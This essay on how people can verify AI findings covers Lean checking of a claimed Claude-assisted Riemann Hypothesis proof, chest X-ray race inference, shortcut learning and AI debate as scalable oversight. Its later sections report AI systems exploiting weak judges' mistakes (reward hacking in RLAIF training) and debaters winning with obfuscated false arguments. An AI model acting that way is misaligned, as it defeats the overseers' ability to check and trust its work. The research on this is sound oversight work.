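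On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, posted a four-page note and a very large Lean library on his personal website. He wrote that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis working with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he divided the credit. He built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts solutions using a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero $m$ times over at every solution, there are at most $d/m$ solutions. But showing that a zero repeats requires derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives.

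Alpöge says that he found a substitute in a chain of transformations, each of which takes the place of one more repeat, and that he guided the project to the right setting for it. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum with $X$ terms, the length was $\sqrt{X}$, which he thought would astonish other mathematicians, according to the part of his note reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted that he is not an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which relied on a machine-written summary, might make no sense. His timeline starts on October 6 with a related argument that OpenAI had published, and ends on November 16.

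This is one person's account, and nobody outside Anthropic can check who contributed what. He also had an interest in it, because the note came out in the same week that Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing horrible and denied that it had a cynical explanation. But with a Lean proof, whether the theorem is true doesn't depend on his motives or understanding.

Early press reports treated the claim as unconfirmed, and Hindustan Times expected that it could take weeks to check that the theorem in the files was really the Riemann Hypothesis. It took about a day. The communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, settled the matter in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of November 21. Its signatories certify that the formal statement of the theorem and its proof are both correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO,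 the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the joint statement.

They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that had appeared nine days earlier. One test is whether the formal statement is right. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which in ordinary notation is

$$\text{for all complex } s:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\; s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\; s \neq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

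The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign the zeta function a value at 1, where it is mathematically undefined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) stated the hypothesis formally before there was any proof, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to fit this proof.

The other tests are whether the library compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a similar one, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. Community members wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools showed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several kernels then accepted the exported proof. The export is inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with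 this check.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains an MIT mathematician's logs of his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. One of the five extends the result to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but the proof doesn't cover some broader versions of the hypothesis. The proof checker nanoda, which is written in a different programming language, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. The library has about 17 million lines, so a person who read 1,000 lines a day would need about 46 years to finish it.

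The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the export, but Sutherland's own runs of that kernel were unfinished on November 20. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that two such runs were still in progress on November 22, though the same kernel had already accepted each file separately. Sutherland also used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run his checks, which would be worrying if readers had to take his word for the results. But he published the files and the commands, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche themselves.

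The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules predated AI.

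Mathematicians have so far learned little from the proof except that the hypothesis is true, which most already believed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understands it yet. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, was excited but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explaining the methods, so mathematicians may soon learn more from the proof.

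Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it, and thezvi relays that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Experts can read his argument but can't yet say whether it is right. They are already sure that Alpöge's proof is right, although they can't yet read it.

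### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. A famous question about them is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with some quantity such as its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found such a breakdown for a fluid under a smooth outside force. The Clay Institute's official wording of the problem allows a force like this. The proof came with a paper, and OpenAI had also formalized it in Lean.

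Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not match. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation with an input $F$ and a solution $N^{-1}F$. The paper and the Lean code give different bounds on the solution:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\quad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size that $F$ and its derivatives up to order $r$ reach, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The paper's lemma bounds $m$ derivatives of the solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses $m+5$. The Lean version is weaker, so it does not confirm the paper's lemma. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure from the one in the paper, using a different argument.

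None of this casts doubt on the final theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own weaker lemma to prove it. But a mathematician who borrows the paper's lemma would be relying on something that no kernel has checked, and a reader who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be learning a different argument from the verified one. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other.

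They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve. This seems less important than it sounds, because it concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent a careful reader from comparing one paper with one Lean library, as they did. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the mismatch in under four minutes.

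Lean's kernel gives the same result whoever had the ideas behind a proof, which is a strength when checking whether a theorem is true but meant that Lean could not help settle the argument over credit. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about related work with Alpöge and about his dealings with OpenAI. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that this related work built on a research program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

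On November 20, the same day as the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge said that they had a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The checks on the Riemann proof are not evidence for this separate claim. To be as sure of it as they are of the Riemann proof, outsiders would have to run their own checkers on published Lean files.

### Results with less checking

Other results from 2026 have been checked to different degrees. In August, Anthropic announced a result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude found after being asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, examined the work, and Claude and a third employee produced a Lean version that passes comparator, one of the two tools that later matched the Riemann statement. So this smaller result had human readers from the start, although they all worked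 for Anthropic.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena, about 45 percent came with some Lean code, and a sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the roughly 400 that had no formal check. That is a low rate, but it may only mean that few people have read those papers closely. The papers with Lean code could also be wrong, because nobody had systematically applied the four tests to them by mid-November.

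People could apply those tests to the Riemann proof in a day largely because experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. A new theorem in an obscure field may depend on dozens of definitions that no expert has looked at. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favor a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages. But they are deeply concerned about calls to do it as fast as possible, which they think would more likely do lasting damage than good. If AI systems write most of the definitions and nobody reads them, a kernel will still accept proofs, but people will lose track of what the theorems mean.

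### Who knows the theorem?

Claude produced most of the Riemann proof, by Alpöge's account, so Claude arguably knows the theorem. The thin sense of "know" used here requires that a system's state would tend to be different if the fact were different. This test is hard to apply to mathematics, because a true theorem could not have been false. A better test is whether anything would have caught a mistake if Claude had made one. Lean would have, so Claude working with Lean has a good claim to know the theorem. It is less clear what Claude knew before Lean accepted the proof, because a system can also produce fluent arguments that are wrong.

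A system that can prove something may still misjudge what it can prove. Thezvi relays a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05 percent chance of succeeding within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

Alpöge understands parts of the argument himself, but for the rest he has to rely on the kernels, as his readers do. The people who ran the kernels know that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Those who checked the definition know that it expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who did neither can know the theorem by trusting both groups, which is how most people know most of mathematics.

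Mathematicians have divided up the work like this before. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages in hundreds of papers, and perhaps nobody has read all of them. But each part had an author who understood it, which isn't true of some parts of the Riemann proof. Appel and Haken also understood why their proof of the four-color theorem worked, though they could not show that their computer had made no mistakes. Alpöge can show that the Riemann proof contains no mistakes but can't fully explain why it works.

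The difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why exists even in small theorems. The sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is always $n^2$; for example, $1+3+5+7=16$. A person could learn this from the fact that a kernel accepted a proof of it, and never be wrong about it. Someone else might picture a square of dots and notice that each new odd number is an L-shaped border that makes the next larger square. She can see why the pattern never fails, and she can try the same idea with cubes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists among the values of mathematics both the understanding that proofs impart and the certainty they give, which it describes as the highest degree of certainty.

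Some uses of a theorem require only knowing that it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. (Mathematicians have since found other tests that don't need it.) The new proof removes that condition, and nobody has to understand the proof to rely on the guarantee. The same is true of many other results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis.

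But mathematicians wanted new ideas as well as confirmation. Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted by Understanding AI, that they prize such problems partly because solving one should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. If Alpöge's library contains ideas like that, people still have to find them. When people formalize a proof themselves, they often start from what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a blueprint, a map of every statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another. The volunteers who formalized the prime number theorem worked from one. For the Riemann proof, mathematicians will have to make the blueprint from the finished code.

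## What can settle a machine's finding where there is no proof?

Nobody can write a formal proof that an X-ray shows pneumonia or that a virus makes a particular enzyme, so people have to check a system's answers to such questions in other ways. They can act on the answers and see whether they work, compare them with answers they already have from another source, or run an experiment.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

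AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its wins are good evidence that its moves are good, but they don't show what it knows that people don't. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles.

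To choose a move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with an inferior one from the same tree. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector $v$ in the space of activations, and that the better continuation contains at least as much of the concept at every step. They then looked for the simplest vector that fits:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

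Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the better and the worse continuation, and $T$ is the last step. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most of the entries to zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced many vectors, most of them useless. To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers trained earlier versions of AlphaZero, from partway through its training, on positions illustrating a concept. They considered a concept only if one of these earlier versions at first chose the final version's move less than 20 percent of the time. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

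The researchers tested novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1 percent. A concept that passes is poorly represented in a sample of human games. This doesn't show that it is new to every human player, but it is hard to think of a better test that doesn't rely on somebody's opinion.

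Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

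In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed Black's king just enough for White to come out ahead by giving up the queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not moved.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group studied other difficult positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers also counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. We have reason to treat closer agreement as better play only because AlphaZero wins so many games.

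### Reading race from X-rays

People sometimes know the right answer but could not have worked it out from the machine's data. A patient can tell a hospital her race, but radiologists generally can't infer it from her chest X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to infer race from such images, using patients' self-reported race as ground truth.

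The researchers measured the models' performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient's image than to a randomly chosen image of someone else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the models had AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99 for Black patients. When they tested each model on the other two collections, the AUCs were still between about 0.96 and 0.98.

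They then looked for simple cues that might explain these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, barely reduced the models' accuracy. In most cases the models did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They even worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists among the researchers could not tell the images were X-rays.

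AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a model on data in which each disease was equally common across groups. This suggests that disease helped the model more than the diagnoses alone would indicate, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images to train on.

The labels show that the models detect something that correlates with race, but not what it is. Later research has found some candidates. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites findings that the patient's position during the X-ray contributes a lot, and that a model can identify race just from the number of pixels at each brightness level. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that models predict race largely from non-biological factors, such as how staff took the image. However, its method describes differences between groups of images, and the models don't necessarily use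 those differences to predict race.

The same caution applies to models that diagnose disease. In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee and colleagues froze a model trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations, with an AUC of 0.86. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information in diagnosis. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model did use it and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell.

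### A classifier that recognizes the hospital

A model can match its labels by using a feature unrelated to what it is supposed to detect. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals. At the first, 90 percent of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second, 10 percent do. A classifier could learn to recognize the first hospital's images, perhaps from a marker in the corner, and label all of them as pneumonia and all the others as free of it. It would be right 90 percent of the time.

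If the developer tests the model on new patients from the same two hospitals, it will again be right 90 percent of the time. But it can't tell a sick patient from a healthy one at either hospital, and what it learned won't help at a third. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that models meant to detect COVID-19 learned which institution an image came from, and that others predicted pneumonia the same way.

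Testing a model under changed conditions can expose a shortcut that a larger test of the same kind would miss. If all the patients come from one hospital, recognizing the hospital no longer helps the model. Gichoya and colleagues trained models on images from a single hospital and a single type of equipment, and the models could still predict race. So differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation.

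Each such test rules out only the cues it changes. If staff at many American hospitals tend to X-ray Black and white patients in different positions, a model that relies on position will pass a test at another of these hospitals. It might fail at a hospital where staff position everybody the same way.

### Experiments and the enzyme dispute

An experiment can settle a question when nobody has the answer yet. In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale reported that they had used a language model trained on single-cell data to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. They wanted a drug that would make tumor cells easier for the immune system to recognize, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. The researchers tested the drug in the laboratory on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Alone, it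 did not increase the cells' display of the molecules that help the immune system recognize them, but with a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, it increased that display by about half. The model had predicted both when the drug would work and when it wouldn't, which is harder to do by luck. But a result in cells in a dish doesn't show that the drug will help patients.

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that is less well confirmed and more disputed. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, which the company narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named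 these enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

With so many candidates, some will look remarkable by chance. If a pattern has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing beside any given gene, we should expect to find it three or four times among 3,500. So it helps to check a pattern against data that wasn't used to find it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) describes such a check. Anthropic's agents retrieved data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in an infected microbe, and reported high levels of RNA from the repeating DNA.

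This is evidence that the repeats do something, but it doesn't show what they do. Anthropic compared the system to CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's researchers have not established what ARTs do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work yet. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told reporters that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

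A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022, and they are in a 2023 patent filing that lists him as a co-inventor. He had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about them. The Irish Times reports that his messages and other records seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others in the field already knew about these systems.

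Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. The company credited Claude with recognizing the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found the pattern too, more than a year earlier, partly by analyzing the same 2022 data.

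Experiments on the viruses can't settle this dispute, because the viruses' genes are the same whoever noticed them first. But the dispute affects how strong the evidence for the finding is. If Claude found the pattern without Mestre's help, two groups reached the same conclusion independently, which makes it more likely to be right, though less so than if they had used different data. If Claude learned it from Mestre, their agreement adds no support, and the episode is little evidence of whether Claude can find things nobody has told it.

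Mestre admits he can't be sure Anthropic relied on his work, and NDTV reports no established evidence that it did. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts. Having outsiders examine the prompts and the agents' logs would help, but it might not reveal what Claude had learned in training. A cleaner test would be to have Claude search for something that no user had ever discussed with it.

### Trusting a method for its record

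Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, ask what could justify relying on computer simulations with too many steps for any person to survey. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following the computation, provided she has grounds to think the simulation is reliable. They describe four sources of these grounds: tests of the program against its equations and against measurements, checks that results survive changes in the assumptions, the method's history of success and failure, and expert knowledge.

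This is roughly what the bystander in the Truetemp story needed. Computational reliabilism is harder to apply to a neural network than to a simulation, because nobody wrote down equations that the network is supposed to solve, so the network's users have to rely more on its history.

The objection is that a record supports only cases like those in it. Suppose cases come in several kinds, that a model is right on a share $a_k$ of the cases of kind $k$, and that this kind makes up a share $w_k$ of all cases. Its overall accuracy is

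$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

If a model gets 95 percent of common cases right and 40 percent of rare ones, and 5 percent of cases are rare, its accuracy is about 92 percent. In a clinic where half the cases are rare, the same model's accuracy falls to 67.5 percent. If a kind of case has never come up before, the model's record contains no information about it. Collecting more of the old cases only gives a more precise estimate of the old average.

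Gichoya and colleagues' results let us test this objection. Their model for chest CT scans had an AUC of 0.96 on patients from the dataset it was trained on, nearly as good as the X-ray models. Its AUC fell to 0.87 and 0.90 on two other datasets, while the X-ray models' AUCs fell much less. The original scores did little to predict this difference. Someone who knew that the CT model was trained on only about 500 patients, and the X-ray models on tens of thousands, might have been more careful.

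*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar contrast with ultrasound videos of the heart. Models that predicted age and sex also worked at other institutions, but the model for race was less accurate and did not transfer well. It seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Doctors already knew that hearts change with age and differ between the sexes, whereas standard heart measurements hardly vary by race. So they had a reason, independent of the models' scores, to expect the age and sex models to transfer.

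A defender of computational reliabilism can count this as expert knowledge, so the objection doesn't refute the view. But it means that a good record is not enough without some reason to think the new cases resemble the old ones.

When a model moves to a new hospital, somebody can eventually compare its answers with the patients' diagnoses and measure how much accuracy it has lost. If nobody can check a system's answers to new questions, people can't measure the loss, and they may not know which differences from the old questions matter.

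## Can a weaker judge check a stronger system by having systems argue?

When nobody knows the right answers and no experiment can reveal them, people may have to judge the work of a system more capable than they are. They can sometimes do this by asking questions. Suppose a color-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him and asks whether she did. If the colors differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about 1 in a million. So if he is right 20 times in a row, she can be nearly certain that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

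This is an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited abilities questions a prover she doesn't trust. She chooses her questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Random questions can also check a calculation that is far too long for the verifier to repeat. Take the formula

$$g(x,y) = 3x + 2xy + y$$

and let $x$ and $y$ each be 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, which add up to 10. Suppose a prover claims that they add up to 12.

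1. The verifier asks for the total over $y$ alone, as a formula in $x$. The true formula is $8x+1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. To reach 12, the prover has to send a false formula, such as $10x+1$.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say $x=5$. The false formula gives 51, and she asks the prover to justify this with a formula in $y$. The true formula is $11y+15$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 41. The prover has to send another false one, such as $21y+15$.
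3. The verifier picks another random number, say $y=7$. The latest formula gives 162. She puts both numbers into the original formula, gets $g(5,7)=92$, and rejects the claim.

A false claim by the prover goes undetected only if a random number falls where a false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, the chance of this is at most 1 in a million in each round. With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four values more quickly. But with 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ values, and she needs only 100 rounds for a formula of this kind.

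Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to prove IP = PSPACE, a theorem which says that an efficient verifier can check answers to exactly those questions that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is who can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. An honest prover can convince the verifier when the answer is right, and any prover has only a tiny chance of doing so when it is wrong. The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, a verifier that makes no mistakes and a question stated exactly enough to turn into a formula, which nobody can do for a question such as which strategy to use in a lawsuit.

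### Letting an opponent find the error

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions that people have to judge in ordinary language. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The judge relies on each system to point out where the other is wrong, instead of asking random questions.

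Their examples include counting primes. Suppose one system, the proposer, claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are only 6. The proposer must give a count for each half of the range. Because the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the other system, the critic, points to that half. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
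|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each stage and that 15 is 3 times 5. Exposing a false total for the first million numbers would take about 20 rounds. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any question a debate can decide, the number of checks the judge needs to make need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length.

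Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. Real systems won't play perfectly, so the proposal depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### Errors that neither side can find

The critic in the prime-counting debate must be able to tell which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments that make this impossible, which they called obfuscated arguments.

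Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of similar length. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both systems can tell that the claim is false. The proposer divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten assertions is false, but the critic can't tell which without factoring the number. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing correctly, and after ten such rounds the chance that the chosen range still contains a factor is 1 in 10 billion. The debate almost always ends up in a range that has no factors, and the proposer wins.

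In this case the judge could run the fast test herself. But a long argument about economics or software may also contain an error that nobody can locate, even when there are good reasons to think it exists. One remedy is to make the proposer write out the whole argument in steps a person can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be too long for even an AI system to produce.

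### Asking for probabilities instead

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic an easier job. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They continue with that part until they reach something a person can judge. In the last round the prover receives

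$$a\,(z - p)$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability and $z$ is 1 if the person finds the statement true and 0 if not. The number $a$ is +1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it accepted it. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the estimator's newer probabilities take the place of the person's verdict, so the estimator also pays for being inconsistent.

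In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten assertions a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't find the false one either, so it will probably choose a true one, and the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the estimate is off by 0.01. So the prover gains very little from an error it can't locate. The rest of its reward depends on the probability the estimator first gave to the prover's answer.

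The theorem has two parts. If a prover often gives wrong answers, some estimator can hold down its average reward while using only moderately more computation than the prover. A truthful prover, on the other hand, can count on a good reward only if it can answer every part of its argument correctly and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

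$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies favor it has a $\rho$ of 4. If a proof has 100 essential steps, $\rho$ can be 100, because a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that systems could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest.

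Their proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the right answers, so nobody can run it and training would have to find the estimator some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading comprehension questions. They report that the pair settled into exploiting weaknesses or exchanging nothing useful. The model had only a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

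### Does the judge lack information or ability?

Many debate experiments have weakened the judge by hiding information from it. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When it saw six pixels, having two agents argue by choosing which ones to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), models argued about a passage that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate did better there than consultancy, where one system argues for an answer without an opponent, but that its advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports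 that training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not help.

These results show that opponents can bring out evidence. But someone supervising a much more capable system may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell whether the reasoning is right. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, came closer to this situation. It had weak models judge tasks in mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden from them, and debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller.

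Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair judging whether the stronger one's answer was correct. On a score that counts right and wrong answers equally, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no real difference for the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and a single critique helped as much as a longer exchange. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

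The weakest judges may need something other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together. This method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest judge but did worse for two stronger ones. Models trying to agree may also settle on a mistake they both make.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges, using 507 participants across all its experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, while consultancy gave no improvement. Every question had two options, so even after debate these judges did only somewhat better than the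 50 percent expected from guessing. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

One of the topics was supersonic aircraft, and some participants initially believed that none had ever existed. They could have corrected this with a reference book, so they largely lacked information. When models were the judges, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. That drop could be due to chance.

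### Training against a judge

When a judge's verdicts are the reward in training, a system can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with competition mathematics. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw the whole problem and solution. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. In one version, the judge read only the solution, and in the other it also read a critique by the model being trained, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

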